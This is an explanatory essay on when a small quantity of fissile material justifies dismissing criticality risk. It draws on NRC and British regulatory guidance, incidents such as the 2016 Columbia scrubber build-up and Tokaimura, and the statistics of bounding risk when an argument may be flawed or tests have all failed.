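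Only the second figure meets the NRC's guideline for "highly unlikely", even though overfilling and flooding are equally rare in both cases. The NRC staff acknowledge that some past applications of double contingency may not have been robust enough to meet the present regulation, typically because they relied on weak administrative controls. Even once in 130,000 years is almost eight times as frequent as the limit for dismissing an external event, which is once in a million years.

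Double contingency is useful only where safety depends on conditions that could change. ONR applies its criticality principles, including this one, to quantities of fissile material that are significant compared with the minimum critical mass. A process with 5 grams of plutonium in total has about 1% of the 0.45 kg limit. Even if someone doubled a batch, flooded the room and surrounded the material with a thick water reflector, there would still be far too little plutonium for a criticality. No plausible combination of changes leads to one, so an analyst would have no pair of changes to count.

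Meeting the double contingency principle also does not make a criticality "not credible" in the sense that would excuse the operator from having controls. NRC staff do not require analysts to include multiple independent failures of designated controls among the "credible abnormal conditions". But a criticality that needs two such failures is remote only because the controls are there and plant staff maintain them. As with the overflow pipe, that remoteness cannot justify having no controls.

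### How little is little enough in a waste package

Under British guidance on radioactive waste, a small quantity of fissile material can justify a lighter assessment but does not always justify dismissing the hazard. Radioactive Waste Management, the body then planning Britain's underground disposal facility, published *Guidance on Demonstrating Criticality Safety for Fissile Waste Packages* in 2020. Companies that package waste have to consider transport, the facility's operation, and the period after it closes. The strictest of the three limits determines how much fissile material a package may contain.

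For most kinds of waste, excluding those that give off a lot of heat, the guidance calls for more evidence as the amount of fissile material rises. The steps below are simplified.

| Fissile material | What the packager provides |
|---|---|
| A few grams in the whole waste stream, or very low concentrations | A simple demonstration, with high-level arguments that criticality is not credible during disposal operations or afterwards |
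| Up to 50 g of plutonium-239, or its equivalent, in each standard package | Evidence that the package meets the conditions of a general assessment |
| Larger amounts in certain common types of waste | Evidence that the package meets the conditions of a more detailed assessment for that type |
| Amounts or packages outside these assessments | An extended or package-specific assessment, or a different way of packaging the waste |

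In the first row, the packager compares the fissile content of the waste stream with published minimum critical masses or concentrations for idealised arrangements. The packager must also show that this content would not challenge criticality safety under transport or disposal conditions. The whole stream contains only a few grams of fissile material, so the dismissal would hold even if all of it went into one drum by mistake.

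The 50-gram packages in the second row don't qualify for the same treatment, even though 50 grams is only 11% of the 0.45 kg limit. Radioactive Waste Management assumes that some packages may stand in stacks seven high, and a stack of seven could hold 350 grams, or 78% of that limit. In its long-term scenario, the containers decay over tens of thousands of years and the fissile material from a whole stack settles into a slab at the bottom. A slab is not the worst possible shape, but the analysts assume the most favourable moderation and reflection for a chain reaction. The packager therefore has to keep each package within its limit and document how.

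The 50-gram figure also applies only if there is no more than 1 kg of graphite, 100 grams of beryllium and 100 grams of material containing deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. If graphite is unlimited, the figure falls to 47 grams. The waste also must not contain substances that would attract fissile material strongly enough to gather it from many packages.

A worked example in the guidance shows how close to the limit such a package may come. A 500-litre drum contains 20 grams of plutonium-239, up to 1 gram of plutonium-241, 5 grams of uranium-233, 25 grams of uranium-235 and 2.5 kg of graphite. It uses about 65% of its allowance for the operating period. One of the two limits for the period after closure weights the isotopes differently:

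0.713 × 20 + 0.77 × 5 + 0.65 × 25 = 34.36 g, against a limit of 36 g

Radioactive Waste Management gives 34.72 g, apparently an arithmetical slip, but the drum passes either way. The drum is at 95% of this limit, and another 3 grams of plutonium-239 would take it over. The limit is quite conservative, so a drum slightly above it would not be about to go critical. But an ordinary measuring error could matter for this drum, while it would not for a waste stream with 5 grams in total.

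The first row has its own weakness, because a disposal facility takes waste from many sources. A hundred streams with 5 grams of plutonium each would bring in 500 grams, exceeding the limit of 450 grams (0.45 kg). That plutonium would have to travel through the facility and collect in one place, which is much harder than settling to the bottom of a stack. Radioactive Waste Management has analysed accumulation from large numbers of packages in a vault, but has not used that analysis to set package limits. The dismissal for each small stream still depends partly on a judgement about the whole facility, which the company packaging the waste cannot make.

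Over time, the decay of plutonium-239 makes a chain reaction a little harder to sustain, even though the uranium-235 it produces is also fissile. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so about 65% of it remains after 15,000 years. But nobody can keep a package dry or intact for that long, and the uncertainties grow. In some of its models, Radioactive Waste Management found that a critical mass could accumulate, or that it could not show the likelihood to be zero.

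In those cases it argues that a criticality would be unlikely and would do little harm so far underground. For the same reason, its probabilistic analysis of the period after closure requires only that k stay below 1, whereas its standard approach requires k to stay below 0.95. These arguments about probability and consequences may well be sound, but they do not show that there is too little material for a criticality.

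### What agreement among experts cannot prove

The British and American bodies broadly agree on when a dismissal is acceptable. The operator compares the stock with a minimum calculated for unfavourable conditions, considers how the stock could grow, and writes down the argument so that someone else can challenge it. The NRC states the independence rule explicitly. ONR and Radioactive Waste Management reach a similar result by treating an enforced mass limit as a safety measure that the operator must justify and maintain.

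That agreement is good evidence, because these specialists know the physics and have studied past accidents. But it is weaker than the same result from several separate investigations. ONR refers its inspectors to national and international standards and to published handbooks of criticality data. Radioactive Waste Management uses ONR's principles and the IAEA's transport regulations, and the NRC builds on ANSI/ANS-8.1. A mistake in a shared source could pass into all of them.

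The wording of a rule may also reflect negotiation. While the NRC was writing its present regulation, industry representatives asked it not to treat criticality accidents as high-consequence events or attach numerical likelihoods to double contingency. In response, the NRC removed explicit mention of criticality from the high-consequence paragraph and wrote a separate requirement. Its staff later concluded that the separate requirement was stricter than the high-consequence paragraph, but that the rule had left the relationship between the two ambiguous. This history doesn't make the regulation unsafe, but it is a reason not to read every phrase as a technical finding.

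A standard also cannot establish the facts about a particular plant. Whoever applies it must judge what counts as a "small fraction", a "convincing argument" or "reasonably foreseeable", and that person may have overlooked a route by which material collects. The NRC forbids dismissing anything that has already happened at a fuel cycle facility, but this corrects such oversights only after the first occurrence. Before then, a competent analyst may wrongly believe that material cannot build up in a piece of equipment, as happened with a scrubber at a fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina.

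## Incidents in which an assumed limit on fissile material failed

Westinghouse's Columbia plant makes power reactor fuel from uranium enriched to at most 5%. In May 2016, workers there began cleaning out a section of a ventilation scrubber that had a limit of 29 kg of uranium. The material they removed turned out to contain 87 kg. The plant's safety evaluation had assumed that only minor amounts would collect in the scrubber. Evidence against that assumption went back ten years, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Augmented Inspection Team Report No. 70-1151/2016-007* (2016).

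### The assumption at Columbia

A scrubber washes fumes and dust out of exhaust air. *Review of S-1030 Scrubber Event* (DeWitt, 2016), a Westinghouse presentation, describes one that draws air from hoods, vessels and cleaning operations and sprays it with recirculating water. The ducts meet in a wide inlet section called the transition, where the air slows before entering a bed of wet plastic packing. The scrubber was large and wet enough for a criticality to occur if enough uranium built up, so safety depended on keeping the mass of uranium low.

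From June 2009 the evaluation set limits of 29 kg of uranium in the transition and 20.82 kg in the packing. The NRC team noted that 29 kg is the minimum critical mass for uranium dioxide mixed with water, so the transition limit itself left no margin. The actual margin came from the assumption that the transition would only ever hold very little uranium.

Westinghouse's evaluation listed seven credible ways for a criticality to happen and designated controls against them, so the company had not formally dismissed the hazard. But the assumption made the scrubber look like a low-risk system, which had much the same effect as a dismissal. Harrison and Smith, both NRC staff, explain in *Perceived Low Risk Processes Can Be Important* that the agency's staff concentrated on the systems that a company's own analysis marked as risky. Neither licence reviewers nor inspectors examined the scrubber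 in depth. Several inspectors said afterwards that a detailed inspection would probably have exposed the weaknesses in the evaluation.

### How changes to the plant undermined it

The scrubber entered service in 2002. It was designed for acidic fumes, but many of the exhausts that later fed it contained ammonia. The NRC team identified several other changes that may have let more uranium in or made it harder to wash out:

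- In 2005 the plant removed filters from ovens that vented to the scrubber, without evaluating the effect on the scrubber's safety.
- In February 2009 it stopped continuously draining off some of the spray water. Fluoride and ammonium then became more concentrated in the water, which favoured uranium compounds that hardly dissolve.
- Also in 2009, it connected exhausts that had previously gone to a different scrubber.
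- In June 2009 it fitted the ovens with new hoods to reduce the dust they sent to the scrubber. The designers relied on a document that underestimated how much dust the air would carry.
- The spray nozzles did not point at the transition as the evaluation required, and nobody had documented the change in their direction.

As the air slowed and cooled in the transition, solids formed and stuck to the surfaces. An outside laboratory identified one of them as ammonium uranyl fluoride, which is only slightly soluble in water. The evaluation had assumed that the uranium would mostly dissolve, so that the spray would wash it away and monthly samples of the liquid would reveal any build-up. These two controls looked independent, but both failed because the deposits did not dissolve readily. The spray left the deposits in place, and the samples did not reveal them.

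Harrison and Smith say the assumptions became invalid as the plant changed, but the NRC team's timeline suggests that the assumption about mass was already wrong when Westinghouse adopted it. In 2006 cleaners removed 23 kg of uranium from the packing, and the transition held more than 29 kg. In May 2009, six weeks before the new evaluation took effect, they again removed uranium-rich material. Neither find exceeded the limit at the time, which was 1,956 kg. The new limit was 67 times lower, but apparently nobody compared it with what the cleaners had found.

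At Columbia, the threshold premise held, but the bound premise was false from the start. Persistence also failed, because several changes probably increased the build-up. Independence failed too, because the claim that only minor amounts would build up relied on barriers, sprays and inspections to limit them.

### Why the inspections missed the build-up

Staff inspected the ducts every quarter and often found material. In August 2014 they recorded a wet green puddle an inch and a half deep, and in March 2015, 64 kg of build-up in ducts leading to the scrubber. The designated control required them to clean out anything thicker than a slight dusting and report its weight to the plant's criticality specialists, but the working procedures required a report only above 19 kg. The 64 kg exceeded even that threshold, but nobody reported it to the specialists.

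The other checks were also inadequate. Gamma survey results depended on who carried out the survey, could not show how much uranium was present, and never reached the level that required action. Samples of the duct material went to the staff who account for uranium stocks, not to the criticality specialists. In January 2014, auditors checked whether staff had copied the ventilation controls correctly from the evaluation into the procedures, but not whether the controls worked.

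By April 2015 the cleaning procedure gave the uranium content of the trapped powder as about 45–48%, but in spring 2016 many staff still believed the deposits were mostly fluoride with little uranium. When a slab of about 20 kg fell into the transition during pressure washing in late April 2016, a process engineer told the operators to carry on because it would dissolve. Two weeks later the operators reported that the slab had not dissolved.

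The main clean-out began on 28 May. On 30 May the laboratory reported that the first seven samples were between 41% and 62% uranium. On 31 May a criticality engineer wrote that the remaining material, which staff had estimated at five to seven buckets, did not threaten the 29 kg limit. He had left out the 43.2 kg of material already removed, which contained about 21 kg of uranium at the eventual average of 47.8%. Five more buckets of similar weight would have added about 15 kg, for a total of about 36 kg. The NRC team found that the process engineer had sent the criticality engineer the first results on 30 May, whereas Harrison and Smith describe him as unaware of them.

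Westinghouse restarted the scrubber on 2 June, the day the last sample results arrived. Staff doubted the results because they expected little uranium, and they looked for a better method of analysis. The company did not shut the scrubber down or notify the NRC until 14 July. It restarted the scrubber on 20 July without inspecting all the packing, then shut it down again eight days later and found that the packing had also exceeded its own limit.

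In these incidents, people had the right measurements but doubted them because they conflicted with the assumed limit, when they should have used them to test that limit. A more accurate instrument might not have helped, since they would have had the same reason to doubt its readings.

### The differing totals

Published accounts of the event give several weights, mostly because the figures cover different things. The uranium limit applies only to the weight of the uranium, not the wet sludge that contained it. *Westinghouse Reported Event #EN52090 60-Day Follow-Up Report* (Parr, 2016) gives the gross weight, and the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Confirmatory Action Letter Inspection Report No. 70-1151/2016-008* (2016) breaks down the later finds.

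| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 210.4 kg | The 36 containers of material from the transition, including the containers |
| 197 kg | The same material without the containers |
| About 100 kg | An early estimate of the uranium in it |
| 87 kg | The uranium in it after fuller analysis |
| 24 kg, including 5 kg of uranium | Material that collected in the transition over the next six weeks |
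| 255 kg | Material later taken from the scrubber body (184 kg) and the packing (71 kg) |

The early estimate apparently came from multiplying the gross weight by the average uranium content (210.4 × 0.478 = 100.6 kg). World Nuclear News' *NRC issues order to Westinghouse fuel facility* still used that estimate in 2017. The NRC does not state how much uranium the 255 kg of material contained, so the 255 kg can't be added to the 87 kg.

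The six-week figure suggests that yearly cleaning was not enough. At 5 kg every six weeks, the transition would gain about 44 kg of uranium in a year and pass its limit after eight months. A single measurement is weak evidence for a rate, and the NRC team considered the earlier rate impossible to determine. But the six-week rate is consistent with the buildup of 87 kg despite workers having pressure-washed the transition in May 2015.

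### Why there was no criticality

The transition held three times the minimum critical mass, and there was plenty of water to slow the neutrons. The material stayed subcritical because most of it was spread out in a trough, which let many neutrons escape. The NRC team thought pressure washing had probably moved it there, "by luck and not by design". They calculated that the same material could have gone critical in a hemispherical heap.

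Westinghouse's analysts calculated a k of about 0.89 for the material as found and estimated that another 310 kg of uranium would be needed to reach the licence limit of 0.98. The NRC team agreed that the material had been subcritical but did not accept that this calculation described the event properly. The analysts had modelled the material as pure ammonium uranyl fluoride, which is about 57% uranium, whereas the samples they used averaged 41%. They had also assumed an enrichment of 4.1%, although the plant's nominal figure that year was 4.391%. The plant's latest validation report did not cover this compound, so nobody knew the bias in the computer program's result.

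The two calculations address different situations. Westinghouse estimated how safe the material was where it lay, but the operators had been breaking it up and moving it for a month without knowing what it contained. Their safety depended more on what shape the material might take next. The material had been able to build up unnoticed because it did not dissolve as the engineer had expected. Harrison and Smith add that this was also fortunate, because it kept the material from forming a critical configuration.

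### What the regulator concluded

The NRC team concluded that the designated controls had not made a criticality in the scrubber highly unlikely, and that no other barrier would have prevented one. The team also found similar untested assumptions in several of the plant's other ventilation evaluations. Harrison and Smith report that similar conditions were later discovered at other fuel plants.

Further inspection also produced a false alarm. In August 2016, Westinghouse staff judged from video that a duct elbow might contain more than 36.5 kg of uranium. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 16, 2016* (2016) records that the material weighed 5.5 kg when removed, and the company withdrew that part of its report. Visual estimates could therefore be too high as well as too low.

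The NRC allowed the affected equipment to restart in October 2016. World Nuclear News gives the date as October 2017, but an NRC inspection report from November 2016 already describes the agency's written consent to the restart. In August 2017 the NRC issued an order committing Westinghouse to improve its scrubbers, survey the plant's safety culture and develop ways to detect abnormal build-up earlier. Because of these commitments, the NRC imposed no fine and issued no citation, though Westinghouse acknowledged the violations.

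### The 1958 accident at Los Alamos

At Columbia the uranium happened to lie in a safe shape, but at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico a criticality accident harmed Cecil Kelley, an operator in a plant that recovered plutonium from residues that contained little of it. The standard account is in *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), which Los Alamos published as report LA-13638.

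The plant's solutions normally contained less than 0.1 gram of plutonium per litre. At that concentration, the roughly 490 litres of liquid in one tank on 30 December 1958 would have contained less than 50 grams. The tank actually contained about 3.2 kg, more than 60 times as much. Workers had been emptying vessels for an inventory, and plutonium-rich solids that they should have handled separately had gone into the tank with the wash acid.

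Even 3.2 kg might have been safe if evenly mixed. The average concentration was about 6.5 grams per litre, slightly below the limit of 7.3 grams per litre for a uniform solution. But the liquid had separated, and an oily upper layer of about 160 litres held nearly all the plutonium, at around 19 grams per litre. The layer was about 20 cm thick and close to critical. When Kelley switched on the stirrer, the liquid moved outwards and up the tank wall, thickening the layer in the middle until it went critical. He died about a day and a half later.

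The assumption of a limit failed here, as it had at Columbia. The separation into layers also shows that a single figure for the whole tank can be misleading.

The laboratory's criticality committee had reviewed the area about four weeks earlier. It already planned to replace the large tanks with narrow pipes, whose shape would have made them safe. Until the pipes arrived, it considered the existing procedures acceptable because they had worked for more than seven years. But the tank had presumably never received such a concentrated load in those years, so the record gave little evidence about what would happen if it did.

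### Tokaimura

In September 1999, workers for the company JCO at Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing a solution of uranium enriched to 18.8% for an experimental reactor. They knew how much uranium they were handling. The rules allowed 2.4 kg of uranium in a batch, but over two days the workers poured seven batches, about 16.6 kg, into one wide precipitation tank.

JCO had already departed from its licensed procedure by having workers dissolve uranium in steel buckets. The workers were then supposed to mix the solution in tall, narrow columns, whose shape would have kept it subcritical, but they used the precipitation tank because it was more convenient. One batch contained about 0.45 kg of uranium-235, and seven contained about 3.1 kg. The published limit at this enrichment lies between the 0.76 kg for fully enriched uranium and the 1.07 kg for 10% enrichment. A single batch was therefore well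 below the limit, but seven contained roughly three to four times the limit.

The solution went critical during the seventh batch and stayed critical, on and off, for about 20 hours. Workers ended the reaction by draining the tank's water jacket, which had been reflecting neutrons back into the solution. Two of the three men at the tank died from the radiation.

McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the accident partly to a belief, at JCO and among its regulators, that a criticality was not credible. As a result, neither had properly reviewed the procedures and equipment. The independence premise failed first, because the 2.4 kg figure was a rule for people to follow, not a limit on what the building contained. Once the workers set the rule aside, the amount in the tank was limited only by how much uranium they had to process.

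### The record of process accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues count 22 criticality accidents from 1953 to 1999 in plants that process fissile material. Nine people died in these accidents, the latest of which was at Tokaimura. The count excludes 38 accidents with reactors and critical experiments, because the people involved were deliberately working close to criticality.

Of the 22 accidents, 21 involved solutions or slurries, and none involved dry powder. The other happened in Siberia in 1978, when workers put several plutonium ingots into a container meant for one. This pattern is consistent with the much lower critical masses of fissile material in water, and liquids also flow into vessels that nobody meant to fill. But we cannot calculate how much riskier solutions are per hour of work, because the review does not report how much of each kind of work plants did.

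The reviewers attributed none of the accidents to a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist. This supports the threshold premise quite strongly, as long as the calculation covers the conditions that arise, but it supports the other premises more weakly. In the accidents at Los Alamos and Tokaimura, a correct calculation of the critical mass would not have helped, because the vessel held an amount or was used in a way that the specialists had not planned for.

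The Columbia scrubber is not counted as an accident because it never went critical, and Westinghouse found the uranium only by opening the scrubber. Limits on mass have therefore failed more often than one would infer from the number of accidents, though nobody can tell from the accident record how much more often.

### Pellets in a drain at Columbia

On 22 April 2026, engineers inspecting old drain pipes at the Columbia plant saw fuel pellets inside. The pipes carry cooling water away from furnaces that bake the pellets. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 01, 2026* (2026) lists about nine pellets stuck in scale in a 4-inch pipe and two more where the pipe widens to 6 inches. Westinghouse's *No Impact Event Notification Made to NRC on Columbia Fuel Fabrication Facility* gives the number as about 20. The first notice was filed the morning after the discovery, so the larger number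 may include pellets found in a later camera inspection, but neither account explains the difference.

The company had not expected pellets there, and it reported a condition that its safety analysis might not have covered. It withdrew the notification on 30 April, after its staff had inspected more of the piping by camera, calculated how water flows through it, and revised the criticality safety evaluation. They concluded that a criticality was not credible.

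The amount found was certainly small. A typical pellet is about a centimetre long and weighs perhaps 8 grams, so 20 would weigh about 160 grams. GNF-A's figures for pellets enriched to 5% imply a minimum critical mass of about 35 kg of uranium dioxide, or some 4,400 pellets. The premise that criticality requires a minimum mass is secure, and so is the limit assumed on the amount present, at least for the pellets that staff saw.

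The dismissal therefore depends on what else may be in the pipes and what could still enter them. The camera inspection addresses the first question, and the flow calculation addresses whether pellets could gather in one place. These are the right things to check, and they go well beyond what staff did in the first weeks of the 2016 event. But the company has not published its results in either notice, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the piping the camera covered, how the pellets got in, or whether the conclusion relies on a screen or a procedure to keep more pellets out. If it does, the independence premise would fail.

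A dismissal made after a discovery is open to bias, because the analysts already know that a "not credible" finding would let the company withdraw its report. However, they can examine a real deposit rather than an imagined one. Westinghouse was right to withdraw its report about the duct elbow in 2016, because staff had by then removed and weighed the material. *UNANALYZED CONDITION* (2026), by the South Carolina campaign group SRS Watch, calls on the NRC to demand a full count of the lost pellets and to make the company's investigation public. Publication would let others check the finding, but the lack of it is not evidence that the finding is wrong.

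### Why these cases give no failure rate

The pellets became publicly known only because Westinghouse reported them before deciding that they posed no credible hazard. Most sound dismissals leave no such record, because when an operator correctly decides that a cupboard holds too little uranium to matter, nothing happens and nobody investigates. Failures, too, are published only if somebody discovers them.

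We therefore cannot divide the known failures by the number of limits that operators have relied on. The accident record is compatible with 20 failures among 100 such limits, which would mean operators should trust almost none of them, or with 20 among 100,000, which would make the method look very good.

The closest thing to a proper sample comes from after the Columbia event, when Westinghouse checked the safety evaluations and controls for equipment with similar weaknesses. Parr reports that the company had completed 122 reviews by September 2016 and that 71 of them had led to corrective actions. Some of those actions were only suggestions for improvement, so the figures do not show that 58% of the assumptions were false. Westinghouse had also chosen the equipment because it resembled something that had just failed, at a plant whose own investigators blamed long-standing weaknesses in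 its safety culture. Estimating a failure rate would require choosing dismissed hazards at random from many plants, opening the equipment and weighing what was inside.

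## How much to trust a limit when the argument for it may be wrong

Nobody knows how often dismissed hazards turn out to be real, so an analyst cannot look up the chance that a particular dismissal is mistaken. But leaving that chance out of the calculation amounts to setting it to zero, and including even a rough guess can change the result a great deal.

### The probability that the argument is flawed

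Suppose an analyst calculates that a harm has a one in a billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of the harm if the analyst's argument is sound. If X is the harm and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the harm has a one in a thousand chance of happening:

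P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the analyst's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the analyst refined the argument until it gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Even an argument that the harm is impossible would set the first term to zero but leave the second unchanged.

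In a bounded-capability argument, A means that all four premises hold. A control that stops 99 out of 100 accidents, whether or not the premises hold, would cut the total probability of an accident from about one in a million to about one in a hundred million.

A wide margin makes harm less likely when the argument is flawed. The limit for plutonium mixed unevenly with water is 450 grams, which is 45 times the stock of a laboratory estimated to hold 10 grams. If the true stock is ten times the estimate, the argument is flawed, but there is still too little plutonium for a criticality. If the estimate were 400 grams, a true stock 15% higher would exceed the limit.

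The probabilities in the second term are hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Safety cases differ from biomedical papers, so one in a thousand is only a plausible order of magnitude for them. The probability of harm given a flaw is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what the flaw is.

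Uncertainty about an argument could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but it is much more likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small by itself.

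The correction also matters much more when the stakes are high. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire is negligible, but the same chance of a billion deaths is 1,000 expected deaths. Most criticality accidents endanger only the people nearby, so a small chance that the argument is flawed may be tolerable for a plutonium store, though it would not be for a hazard that could cause a global catastrophe.

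Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that we should take the analyst's figure at face value and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the combined probability is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the analyst's figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

An argument about risk can be wrong in its theory, its model or its calculation. The theory is the general science, the model applies it to a particular system, and the calculation works out the model's result. For a uranium store, the theory describes how neutrons behave, the model describes what is in the room and how it is arranged, and the calculation gives the neutron multiplication factor, k.

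The main mistake at the Columbia plant was the modeling assumption that uranium in the scrubber would dissolve. More precise calculations would not have corrected it.

Small chances of error add up in a long argument. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York State, put the risk of a disaster below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the argument would be about 0.3%.

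The analysis turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that planets and stars have survived natural particle collisions, but anyone able to observe this must live where a planet has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held although the original argument was incomplete.

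### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released enough energy, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. But nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb test in July 1945.

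Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in 1946 in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than radiation carries the energy away. They had no measurements of the fusion rate, so they estimated it from the size of the nitrogen nucleus. They calculated that radiation would carry energy away faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature they considered.

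They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", so ignition would need a factor of 1 or less. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their finding that it fell to about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, which is over 100 billion degrees. At that temperature, gains would have matched losses if nitrogen fused about 60% more readily than they assumed. This would be a thin margin for a fusion rate that nobody had measured, although Wiescher thinks their estimate was probably a reliable upper limit.

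The second part of the argument was that the bombs of the time could not heat the air to anything like 10 MeV. Wiescher and Langanke put the actual temperature at a few million degrees. So even if the estimate of the fusion rate was too low at extreme temperatures, the air would not get that hot. Konopinski and colleagues still asked for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

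LA-602's conclusion about temperature did not cover bombs much more powerful than those then under consideration. Within a decade, the United States was testing hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful as the 20-kiloton bomb of 1945, so the persistence premise needed new support. Physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee began measuring fusion rates with a new accelerator in 1952 and found that nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

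LA-602 left out one reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had roughly doubled the share of carbon-14 in the air. The omission did not affect the conclusion about ignition, but it shows that a careful list of reactions can still be incomplete.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

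The usual explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, part of the bomb's fuel, as almost inert. Fast neutrons can turn lithium-7 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, so ignoring this reaction could make the predicted yield too low. Ord and colleagues use this case as an example of a model that was too narrow.

But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. When they recalculated the explosion with modern Los Alamos programs, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with different programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect the original calculations had another fault, perhaps in their description of materials under extreme conditions, but say the real cause may never be fully understood.

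They do not publish the detailed results, so outsiders cannot check how small the contribution was. They also explain why the older account seemed convincing. Between March and July 1954, Los Alamos's estimate of tritium production from lithium-7 rose more than sixfold. The physicists had known too little about lithium-7, and it was natural to assume that this explained why the yield had been much higher than expected.

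Under either explanation, experts underestimated Castle Bravo's yield by a factor of about two. If Bates and Chadwick are right, correcting the lithium data would not have fixed the calculation. Analysts therefore need some margin for unidentified errors, even after they think they have found the cause of the last failure. Castle Bravo involved a failed yield prediction rather than a dismissed hazard, and we cannot tell from one case how often such predictions fail.

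### What a run of failed attempts shows

When no physical theory sets a limit, people may try to establish one by testing. They might try a lock a hundred times with different picks, or give an AI model a hundred attempts at a task. If every attempt fails, they can work out how high the true success rate could be.

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others. The probability that one attempt fails is 1 − p, so the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

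(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 10 attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 26%, and if 100 all fail, it is about 3%. If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%. When the number of failed attempts, n, is large, the limit is close to 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 failed attempts to bring it down to 0.1% and about three million to reach one in a million.

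A rate that is easy to miss in 100 attempts can still produce many successes if people later make 1,000.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 100 attempts | Average successes in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 5 | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 5% | 30 | Over 99.9% |

If the true success rate were 1%, more than a third of testers who made 100 attempts would see no successes. Another thousand attempts would produce about ten successes on average, so those testers would be wrong to conclude that success was impossible. Judging a test therefore requires considering how many attempts people could make in use, as well as how many the testers made.

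### Why correlated attempts show less

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If a tester tries ten locks ten times each, a lock that resists the first attempt may well resist the next nine for the same reason. If attempts on the same lock always had the same result, the 100 attempts would give no more information than ten, and the upper limit would be 26% rather than 3%.

Attempts that are only partly correlated also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of attempts as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between attempts in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 100 attempts count as about 18, and the upper limit is roughly 15%.

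Repeating a test does not reduce the uncertainty from a fault that affects every attempt. Suppose inspectors sweep a room 100 times for radioactive material, and there is a 10% chance that their detector is broken. They have at least a 10% chance of finding nothing, however much material is there, so no number of further sweeps with that detector can establish a limit on the amount with 95% confidence. They would learn more by testing the detector once on a known radioactive source.

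### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem when they had to show that a program would almost never fail. Civil aircraft rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

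They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a program that has run for some time without failing. Under their assumptions, the program has an even chance of running for that long again before its first failure. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

For an observer who begins with no knowledge of the success rate, the probability of success on the next trial, after n successes in n independent trials, is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The same formula gives the probability of another failure after a run of failures, so after 100 failed attempts the observer should give the next attempt a 1 in 102 chance of success. This is lower than the 3% upper limit because it is an average over the possible rates, while the upper limit is a cautious bound.

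Someone with good reason to expect a very low failure rate can justify a stronger claim, but most of the confidence then comes from that reason rather than from the tests. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing would essentially have to believe the claim before starting.

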